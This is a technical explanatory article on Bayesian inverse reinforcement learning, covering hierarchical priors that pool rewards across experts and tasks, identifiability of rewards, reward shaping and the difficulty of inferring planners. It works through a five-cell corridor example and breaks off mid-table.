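# Priors that relate tasks and experts in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

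## Inferring rewards from behaviour, for one expert and for several

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The observed agent is called the expert, and a recorded sequence of its states and actions is called a demonstration.

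Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning under that name in 1998, though control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem since the 1960s (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list applications that include learning helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot and predicting taxi drivers' routes. They also give a reason to infer the reward instead of just copying the behaviour. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward usually still applies and yields a new policy.

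Demonstrations often come from several experts, or from one expert at several tasks. Two drivers on the same road may weigh speed against safety differently, but their preferences are probably related, so an observer should learn something about one driver by watching the other. How much the observer should learn is an assumption, which Bayesian inference encodes in the prior.

### A corridor with five cells

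The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action.

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The actions "left" and "right" each move it one cell, except that a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is 1 for every step the agent spends in cell 5 and 0 for every step elsewhere. The discounted return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is 0.9 in this example. An agent that stays in cell 5 forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The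 best possible return is 9 from cell 4, 8.1 from cell 3 and 7.29 from cell 2.

The optimal action value Q_r(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, when the reward function is r. In cell 3, "right" leads to cell 4 and has the value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. "Left" leads to cell 2 and has the value 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, because the agent can still turn round. A single wrong step therefore lowers the expected return by about 1.5 units.

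### The posterior for one expert

Real experts make mistakes, so the model needs a rule that links rewards to imperfect actions. The common choice is the softmax policy:

π(a | s, r, c) = exp(c Q_r(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q_r(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available to the expert in state s. The inverse temperature c measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At c = 0 the expert acts completely at random, and as c grows without limit the policy becomes optimal (*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In cell 3 of the corridor, the expert steps right with probability 0.82 if c = 1 and 0.96 if c = 2.

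The first to treat the problem in Bayesian terms, in 2007, were Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise its reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. Under those assumptions the probability of a demonstration d, with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T, is a product of two kinds of factor:

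P(d | r, c) = [p(s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) ⋯ p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})] × [π(a₁ | s₁, r, c) ⋯ π(a_T | s_T, r, c)]

The first bracket describes the environment and the second the expert. Bayes' theorem multiplies this expression by the prior P(r) and divides by the sum (or integral) of the same product over all candidate rewards. Since the first bracket does not contain r, it appears as a common factor above and below the line and cancels:

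P(r | d, c) ∝ P(r) × π(a₁ | s₁, r, c) ⋯ π(a_T | s_T, r, c)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for any policy that depends only on the current state. The environment still matters after the cancellation, because each Q_r depends on the transition probabilities. An observer who is wrong about where actions lead will compute the wrong action values and misjudge the expert's rewards.

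Ramachandran and Amir's own likelihood treats the normalising factor as a constant, whereas the denominator of the softmax changes with r. Their posterior is therefore proportional to P(r) exp(c Σ Q_r(s_t, a_t)), and adding the same positive amount to the reward of every state raises a reward function's score without changing what the expert would do. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this choice of likelihood "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach, but grant that a maximum-entropy argument might justify it. The later work uses the softmax with its full denominator. If c is unknown, it also gets a prior, for which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used a gamma distribution.

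The posterior rarely has a closed form, so it is usually sampled with a Markov chain that proposes a new reward at each step and accepts or rejects it. This is slow because the optimal action values must be recomputed for every proposal. Choosing a policy, however, requires only the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the posterior mean. This policy can be better than the expert's own, since it pursues the expert's goals without the expert's mistakes. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis' simulations, on random decision processes and random mazes with softmax demonstrators, it was better even when the demonstrator was close to optimal.

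### Why the prior carries weight

Suppose an observer sees the expert start in cell 3 of the corridor and step right twice, and knows that c = 1. If the reward is 1 in cell 5 only, the probability of these two actions is 0.70. If it is 1 in both cell 4 and cell 5, the probability is 0.60. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and gives 0.25. If the observer initially thought these three rewards equally likely, their probabilities are now 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, so the observer still can't be confident which is right. Arora and Doshi mention the all-zero reward as the extreme case of this difficulty, since it makes any behaviour optimal. The softmax at least makes this reward less likely than one that favours what the expert did.

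The reward in cell 1 is harder to infer. If the reward in cell 5 stays at 1, the reward in cell 1 can be any number up to 0.81, including a penalty of any size, and an optimal agent in cells 2 to 5 will still head right. The action values in cells 3 and 4 stay the same, and so does the likelihood. Within that range, the posterior for the reward in cell 1 therefore has the same shape as the prior. More visits to cells 3, 4 and 5 would not provide more information about it, but a run that began in cell 2 would, because the value of stepping left from there depends on the reward in cell 1.

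Bajgar and colleagues separate this kind of uncertainty, which comes from having few demonstrations, from ambiguity that no amount of data removes. In both cases, inferences about what the data leave undetermined depend on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir give some evidence that a good prior helps. They simulated adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon, and compared uniform and Gaussian priors, which treat each state's reward as independent of the others, with a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. The inferred rewards were clearly closer to the truth under the prior that related neighbouring states. That prior related states within a single task, but the same reasoning applies to priors that relate different tasks.

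### Three ways to treat several demonstrations

Suppose we have M demonstrations d₁, …, d_M, where a policy π_m produced d_m in pursuit of a reward r_m. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) points out that m can index either different tasks performed by one expert or different experts performing one task, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

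An analyst can fit a separate, unrelated reward to each expert, which statisticians call no pooling, or separate fitting. Complete pooling fits one reward to all the demonstrations. Under partial pooling, each expert has their own reward, but the rewards come from a common population whose properties the analyst estimates at the same time. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, places the three approaches on a scale of population variance, with separate fitting at infinite variance and complete pooling at zero.

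The tutorial uses an old baseball example, the hits of 18 players in their first 45 times at bat. Complete pooling estimates everyone's chance of a hit at about 0.27. Separate fitting gives Roberto Clemente, who started best, 0.40, which almost nobody sustains, and he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. The lecture notes *Exchangeability and hierarchical models* list partially pooled estimates for the same players. When both sets of estimates are compared with the rest of the season, the partially pooled ones have a total squared error about 70 per cent lower than the raw averages used in separate fitting, and are closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente is one of the three exceptions, with a partially pooled estimate of 0.290. Giving every player the common average would have done nearly as well as partial pooling here, so the example is better evidence against separate fitting than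 against complete pooling.

Complete pooling can do more damage with rewards, because experts may want incompatible things. A single fit then recovers an averaged reward "that fits no individual expert well", in the words of *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026). In the corridor, averaging an expert who wants cell 1 with another who wants cell 5 would give a reward that mildly favours both ends. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf measured the effect in simulation, with one 50-step demonstration per task and demonstrators at c = 8. As the number of tasks grew, a model with one shared reward slowly got worse, while their partially pooled model improved. However, they drew the task rewards from the kind of population their model assumes, so the comparison shows how much partial pooling helps when that assumption is right.

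### The hierarchical model

Partial pooling needs a model with one more level than the single-expert case. In the form that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave it, it is a chain:

1. A population distribution ψ comes from the hyperprior η.
2. For each m, a reward r_m comes from ψ, independently of the other rewards once ψ is fixed.
3. The reward r_m, together with an inverse temperature c_m, determines the softmax policy π_m.
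4. The policy π_m, acting in the environment, produces the demonstration d_m.

The analyst chooses η and observes the demonstrations, but the variables between them in the model are unknown. If ψ is, for example, a Gaussian or Dirichlet distribution with unknown parameters, then η is a prior on those parameters. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also place a hyperprior on the distribution of the c_m, so that the analyst can infer how reliable experts in the population tend to be.

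No arrow in this chain runs from one expert to another. If ψ were known, d₁ would have no bearing on r₂ at all. With ψ unknown, the posterior for the second expert is

P(r₂ | d₁, d₂) ∝ P(d₂ | r₂) × ∫ ψ(r₂) p(ψ | d₁) dψ

The first factor is the second expert's likelihood. The integral is the prior for r₂, averaged over the observer's beliefs about the population after seeing expert 1. Only the integral depends on d₁.

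In the corridor, suppose every expert wants either the right end (a reward of 1 in cell 5) or the left end (a reward of 1 in cell 1), and c = 1 for all of them. Suppose also that either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the population want the right end, with equal probability. Before any data, the probability that expert 2 wants the right end is 0.50. Expert 1 then starts in cell 3 and steps right twice, which is about 20 times as probable for someone who wants the right end as for someone who wants the left. This raises the probability of the 90 per cent population to 0.86. The probability that expert 2 wants the right end therefore rises to 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.79, even though there are no data on expert 2 yet. Expert 2 then takes one step left from cell 3.

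| Probability that expert 2 wants the right end | Before any data | After expert 1 steps right twice | After expert 2 steps left once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fitting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Partial pooling | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Complete pooling | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Under partial pooling, each expert's steps affect what an observer infers about the other. Expert 2's step to the left lowers the probability that expert 1 wants the right end from 0.95 to 0.89. Which of the three rows an observer should trust depends on how alike the experts are, and three observed steps are not enough to determine that.

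### Exchangeability

Drawing all the rewards from one ψ assumes that the experts' labels carry no information. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint probability of r₁, …, r_M stays the same under any reordering of the indices. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. For example, five cards dealt from a pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

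A theorem that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement of symmetry to the hierarchical model. As Bernardo (1996) states it in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, if parameters such as the r_m belong to a sequence that could go on indefinitely and is exchangeable throughout, they behave like a random sample from some population distribution, and there must be a prior over that distribution. An analyst who sees no relevant difference between the experts is therefore committed to some ψ and some η. The theorem establishes only that these exist, so the analyst still has to find reasonable ones.

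Bernardo also gives an example where one would hesitate to assume exchangeability. In a drug trial with several doses, and with men and women from different ethnic groups, the responses may not all be exchangeable, though it would often be reasonable to treat them as such within a single combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. A set of demonstrations from three flying instructors and ten pupils has the same problem. The obvious remedy is to give each group its own population, or to let ψ depend on experience. Statisticians used to accept exchangeability less readily than they do now. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recounts how Oscar Kempthorne, discussing Lindley and Smith's landmark 1972 paper on hierarchical models, asked whether an exchangeable prior was "practically realistic". His question is still worth asking when one knows something about the individual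 experts beyond their demonstrations.

### A posterior over the population, or a single estimate

There are two ways to handle the unknown ψ. Hierarchical Bayes, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use, averages over the posterior distribution of ψ, as in the formula for r₂ above. Empirical Bayes uses the demonstrations to pick a single best-fitting ψ, for instance by maximum likelihood, and then treats it as known. This is often easier to compute and needs no hyperprior. Its main defect, according to the lecture notes on hierarchical models, is that it ignores the uncertainty about the population.

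With few experts, the defect can be serious. In the corridor example, if the share of experts who want the right end can be any number from 0 to 1, its maximum-likelihood estimate after expert 1's two steps is exactly 1. Empirical Bayes would then assign probability 1 to expert 2 wanting the right end, and no number of steps to the left by expert 2 could lower that probability unless the share were estimated again. With many experts, the posterior over ψ is usually narrow, so the two methods should give similar answers.

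A drawback of hierarchical Bayes is that someone has to choose η. Making the hyperprior too vague can leave the posterior improper, meaning that it does not integrate to one. The notes give an example with normal distributions in which the customary vague hyperpriors, which are themselves improper, have this effect. The sampler for that model looks ordinary and would still run. The notes recommend checking that the posterior is proper, or using a wide but proper hyperprior.

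## Deciding what the tasks or experts have in common

The hierarchical model links demonstrations through ψ, but an analyst must first decide which unknowns are the same across demonstrations, which are only similar, and which are unrelated. The unknowns are the reward, the inverse temperature and, if the softmax policy is in doubt, the expert's whole way of planning. Some differences between experts have no effect on behaviour, so inferences about them depend entirely on the prior.

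### Four patterns of sharing

Let ξ be the population distribution of the inverse temperatures, just as ψ is the population distribution of the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hyperprior under which ψ and ξ are independent, so the prior for all M demonstrations has two factors:

P(r₁, …, r_M, c₁, …, c_M) = [∫ ψ(r₁) ⋯ ψ(r_M) dη(ψ)] × [∫ ξ(c₁) ⋯ ξ(c_M) dη(ξ)]

Four common situations lead to versions of this prior. In the last row, g is a planner, meaning any rule that turns an environment and a reward into a policy.

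| Situation | Example | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, several tasks | A taxi driver on trips to different places | [∫ ψ(r₁) ⋯ ψ(r_M) dη(ψ)] × p(c) |
| Several experts, one task | Commuters who weigh speed against safety differently | [∫ ψ(r₁) ⋯ ψ(r_M) dη(ψ)] × [∫ ξ(c₁) ⋯ ξ(c_M) dη(ξ)], with ψ narrow |
| One reward, different skill | An instructor and a pupil landing the same aircraft | p(r) × [∫ ξ(c₁) ⋯ ξ(c_M) dη(ξ)] |
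| One way of planning, different rewards | A person who never looks more than a few steps ahead | [∫ ψ(r₁) ⋯ ψ(r_M) dη(ψ)] × p(g) |

The taxi driver and the commuters have the same formal model and differ only in which part of the prior is narrow. For the taxi driver, η allows only distributions ξ that put all their weight on a single unknown value, so every c_m is equal, while ψ can be wide because the destinations differ. For the commuters, η gives higher probability to a ψ that is narrow around some unknown common reward, and ξ can be wide.

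If ψ has zero width, the commuters' model becomes the instructor and pupil's model. The planner model extends the taxi driver's model, since a softmax policy with one unknown c is a simple case of a shared planner.

### Reward size and skill

Doubling a reward function doubles every action value. The softmax policy depends only on the product c Q_r(s, a), so doubling the reward and halving c leaves behaviour unchanged. In the corridor, if the reward in cell 5 is 1 and c = 1, the expert steps right from cell 3 with probability 0.82. If the reward is 2 and c = 0.5, the values of "right" and "left" double to 16.2 and 13.12, and the probability is again 0.82. The same holds in every other environment, so no further observation can distinguish the two combinations of reward and c.

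When there are several demonstrations, the choice of which parameters they share determines how an observer interprets a difference in reliability. Suppose one expert steps right from cell 3 in 82 per cent of cases and another does so in 96 per cent. If both have the same inverse temperature c, the second expert's reward is twice as large. If both have the same reward, the second expert's c is twice as large. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so an analyst who wrongly assumes equal skill will mistake a difference in skill for a difference in what the experts want.

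Someone who only wants a good policy for one expert can ignore the scale of the reward function, because r and 2r have the same optimal policies. The scale matters when a model averages or compares rewards from different experts, as one with a population distribution does. One remedy is a prior that fixes the scale of every reward function, such as a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states sum to one.

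Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour either. In the corridor, adding 1 to every reward raises every action value by 10. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls ambiguities of scale and shift "representational" and compares them to a choice of units. It contrasts these with "experimental" ambiguity, where two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

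### Reward shaping

A further ambiguity comes from reward shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. Along any path, the expert loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so each action value Q_r(s, a) changes by −Φ(s). This change is the same for every action in a state, so the softmax policy does not change.

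In the corridor, let Φ be 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds 0.9 for "right" in cell 3 and for "left" in cell 5, and subtracts 1 for either action in cell 4. From cell 3, "right" is now worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 8.1, as before. In cell 4 both actions lose 1, so the difference between them is also unchanged.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that when c is known and the reward depends only on state and action, shaping is the only ambiguity left by a complete softmax policy. The reason is visible if one solves for the reward. Bajgar and colleagues build their method on the fact that it is much easier to go from action values to rewards than the other way. Applied to the softmax policy, that step gives

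r(s, a) = (1/c) log[π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s)] + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

where v(s) is the best return obtainable from state s. The policy fixes the first term but places no restriction on v, and every choice of v gives a reward that fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding result for a close relative of the softmax expert, one who receives a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. They also explain it by counting. A reward for the corridor has ten entries, one for each of two actions in five cells. The policy supplies five independent probabilities, one per cell, so five numbers remain free.

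Adding experts with different rewards in the same corridor does not help, because each expert brings five more free numbers, making fifty for ten experts. A population distribution links these numbers across experts, but the demonstrations contain no information about any of them, so their posterior comes from η. An expert with the same reward and the same c would repeat the first expert's policy.

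Restricting the form of the reward can narrow the possible rewards further. If the reward depends on the state alone, the last two terms of the formula must cancel any variation between actions in the first. In the corridor, this determines v up to a constant, so an observer who knew c and the policy in all five cells could recover the reward up to a constant from one expert.

### One reward in several environments

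The two rewards are indistinguishable in the open corridor, but they lead to different behavior if someone locks a door between cells 3 and 4. An expert in cell 3 who only wants to reach cell 5 can no longer get there, and steps left or right with equal probability. An expert with the shaped reward still collects 0.9 for every push against the door, and with c = 1 chooses "right" with probability 0.85.

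Cao and colleagues show when two environments are enough. They assume that both experts pursue the same reward and that the observer knows their full policies, c, the discount factors and the transition probabilities. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function, v₁ or v₂. Setting the formulas equal gives one linear equation for every state and action. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine a value function up to a constant, the equations also determine the reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, the experts do not share a reward.

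*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a computable test. Let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Each action gives a block [I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ], and the blocks are stacked into one matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

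For the corridor, the required rank is 9. The open and locked corridors together reach only 6, because they cannot detect potentials with equal values in cells 3 and 4. Two experts in the open corridor reach 9 if their discount factors are different and known. Differences in patience can therefore reveal more than a change in the environment. Guessing unknown discount factors is risky, however. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward from the set of solutions. In its experiments, when there were many sufficiently varied experts, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward, which made both the reward and the discount factors easier to identify.

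In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, random environments with 18 states and 5 actions met the rank condition in all 100 trials. Two 100-cell grids that differed only in how often a move failed to go as intended also met it. Small errors in transition probabilities estimated from data can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues derive a stricter test that requires the condition to hold by a margin.

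No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the actions and of everything else. A person who enjoys sunshine cannot cause it, so the enjoyment never affects their decisions. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with an investment model in which a firm's productivity fluctuates on its own. The model has 400 states, and two experts gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

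An analyst often does not need to identify the reward fully. Any reward that fits the experts in two environments will yield an optimal policy in a third if observing an expert there would not narrow the possible rewards further. In a 400-state grid with wind, the reward was never fully identified, but a reward recovered from four experts under different winds gave optimal behaviour under a new wind.

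All these results assume a reward that depends on the state and action. If the shaped reward is instead given for actually arriving in cell 4, pushing against the locked door yields no reward and the ambiguity returns. This kind of shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities, so only a different discount factor could reveal it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can even have arbitrary expected values in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ. An analyst who says that two tasks share a reward therefore has to specify exactly what stays the same when the environment changes.

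### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can design environments and watch an optimal expert act in each. Rewards depend only on the state. The observer first has the expert choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and halves the list of candidates in each round until the best and worst states are known. In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the best or worst state. The observer adjusts the odds until the expert is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

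Because the observer can test all states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the number of environments is about 21. The reward's scale and shift remain undetermined, as they must for an optimal expert.

Few observers have that much control, but one who can move the walls of a maze comes closer. Amin and Singh simulated a 10-by-10 maze in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They ran a standard method on 100 mazes, one at a time, with a range of settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings had an average error above 5 for the cell where it was furthest off.

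### An unknown reward added to a known one

Most tasks combine an explicit goal with standing preferences that nobody spells out. A driver who wants to park also wants to avoid boxing in the neighbours. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward in task m as r_m = b + k_m, where k_m is known and b is an unknown background reward that stays the same across tasks. The prior pools b completely and needs no population distribution for the rest:

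P(b, r₁, …, r_M) = p(b), with r_m = b + k_m for every m

The known part also fixes the scale of b. If k_m gives 2 units for parking quickly and the driver declines because doing so would block a neighbour, b must penalise blocking the neighbour by at least 2 units. Doubling b without doubling k_m would change some decisions. Amin and colleagues prove that decisions across all possible tasks determine b up to a constant shift.

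In the main setting, someone else chooses the tasks, possibly to make the learner fail. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the learner has made a mistake and the human demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in d dimensions) that contains all values of b still considered possible, and acts as if b were at its centre. Each mistake shows that b lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

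Every mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, while values very close to the true b always survive. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

where d is one less than the number of states. For the five-cell corridor with ε = 0.1, this allows about 175 mistakes over any sequence of tasks, however long. (Returns here are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that they have the same scale as the rewards.) Amin and colleagues also show that in the worst case any learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable.

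The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner finds b. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never learn anything more. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can identify b to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. In both settings the human must demonstrate optimal behaviour, and in the first they must also recognise when the learner's policy is not good enough.

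### Reward and planning

Everything so far has assumed that the observer knows an expert's planner, meaning how the expert turns rewards into actions, apart from the value of c. But people also err systematically. For example, they underestimate how long work will take, or give in to a temptation they had planned to resist. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both the planner and the reward.

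Any policy can be produced from any reward by a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Every reward is therefore compatible with everything a person does. Whichever policy an observer adopts on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss. Observing more tasks does not help, because the planner can be arbitrary in each of them.

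The usual answer to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One pairs a zero reward with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does with a planner that maximizes immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the behavior unchanged. For example, an expert who wants cell 5 and plans perfectly behaves exactly like one who hates cell 5 and always picks the worst possible plan. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

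The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, citing disagreements about what is rational and the amount of detail needed to describe human biases. The results about simplicity also hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. The reversed explanation is troubling even without the conjecture.

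They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards or rationality that cannot come from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. The softmax policy with a positive c is one such assumption, and it rules out the reversed planner from the start.

### Learning a planner that the tasks share

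Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weaker assumptions that would still work. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, as in the last of the four patterns. This rules out a planner that is arbitrary in each task, but not the reversed planner, so they also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

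They represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of optimal values. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks and then searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

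The test used 8,000 demonstrations in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these demonstrations came with the reward attached. Six of the twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator planned without noise: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two that discounted the future inconsistently, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping. The other six were softmax versions of the same planners. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent could collect by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

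| Model of the planner | Average over twelve demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained to be softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
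| Network learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Near-exact calculation of optimal values | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming a fixed one if one of the two extra assumptions was made. Without either, the inferred rewards were practically useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with a near-exact calculation raised the score to 98.1 per cent, a larger gain than learning the planner usually brought. They conclude that the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of its flexibility. The averages are somewhat more favourable to learning the planner. The near-exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, and its average was well below those of both successful learned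 planners, so an accurate planner with the wrong assumption about noise can do worse than an inaccurate one that adapts.

These demonstrators were all simulated, and each kept the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues consider a common planner a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits and rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Someone may plan a route carefully but their finances badly, and a planner learned from both would distort the rewards inferred for each.

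## Drawing every reward from one population

An analyst who assumes that the tasks have different but related rewards must still choose distributions for ψ and η. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a complete set, which they call the multitask reward-policy prior. Their choices affect what an observer can infer and how hard the posterior is to compute.

### The model line by line

In symbols, their version of the hierarchical model is:

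1. (ψ, ξ) ~ η
2. r_m ~ ψ
3. c_m ~ ξ, where ξ = Gamma(g₁, g₂)
4. π_m = the softmax policy for r_m with inverse temperature c_m
5. d_m ~ π_m, acting in the environment

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and lines 2 to 5 repeat for every m from 1 to M.

Line 1 draws two populations independently from the hyperprior, one of rewards and one of inverse temperatures. Before there are any data, learning that the experts are careless would therefore reveal nothing about what they want. Given the data, the two populations are no longer independent. If an expert steps left from cell 3 of the corridor, it may want something on the left or it may have made a mistake, and evidence against one explanation is evidence for the other.

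Line 3 draws each expert's reliability from a gamma distribution, which produces only positive numbers. For a single expert, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had fixed this distribution at Gamma(1, 1). Its mean is 1 and only about one draw in 3,000 exceeds 8, yet some of their later simulated demonstrators had a reliability of 8. When g₁ and g₂ are unknown, a few reliable experts can shift the distribution upwards, so the observer expects the next expert to be more reliable.

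Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call the softmax form in line 4 "rather awkward and hard to justify", and developed an alternative that puts the prior on how close each expert is to optimal.

### Why the rewards sum to one

In the earlier model for one expert, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew each state's reward from its own Beta distribution, which produces a number between 0 and 1. Their experiments used Beta(1, 1), which makes all values in that range equally likely, whatever the rewards of the other states. This prior allows both a reward of 1 in cell 5 with c = 1 and a reward of 0.5 with c = 2, although the two lead to identical behaviour.

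The multitask model treats the reward as a fixed total of 1 that each task divides among the states. The usual distribution over such divisions is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter a_s for each of the n states, and its density is proportional to

r(1)^(a₁ − 1) × ⋯ × r(n)^(a_n − 1)

The Dirichlet prior rules out a reward of 0.5 in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say the advantage of this prior is that it clearly separates the reward from c.

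The separation is incomplete, however, because behaviour also stays the same when every reward rises by a constant. Adding 1 to each cell of the corridor reward (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and dividing by 6 gives (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3), which also sums to one. An expert who pursues this reward with c = 6 acts exactly like one who pursues the original with c = 1. A population of nearly flat rewards and very reliable experts can therefore look just like one of concentrated rewards and less reliable experts. Requiring the lowest reward to be zero as well would remove this ambiguity.

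Because the rewards have a fixed total, the model can represent one expert caring ten times as much about the outcome as another only by giving the first expert a higher c. Rewards also cannot be negative. This hardly matters in the corridor, because the task never ends and a penalty of 1 in cell 3 is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1/4 in each of the other cells with c four times as large.

Adding a constant to every reward can change what an expert does if the expert can end the task. An agent that receives a negative reward at every step will head for the exit, but it may prefer to stay if the constant makes all the rewards positive. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with nine cells, in which the expert heads for a final cell worth 10. The paper's Gaussian prior allows negative rewards, and the posterior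 for the final cell includes some mildly negative values, because the expert might only be escaping worse cells. A Dirichlet prior doesn't allow negative rewards, so it would rule out that explanation before the observer saw any data.

### What the Dirichlet parameters express

Let a₀ be the sum of the parameters. The average reward of state s across tasks is a_s/a₀, which I will call its share for short, and the variance is share × (1 − share)/(a₀ + 1). The relative sizes of the parameters therefore determine what the average task looks like, and their sum determines how closely individual tasks resemble it. With three states:

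| Parameters | Average reward of each state | Standard deviation for state 1 | What the tasks have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
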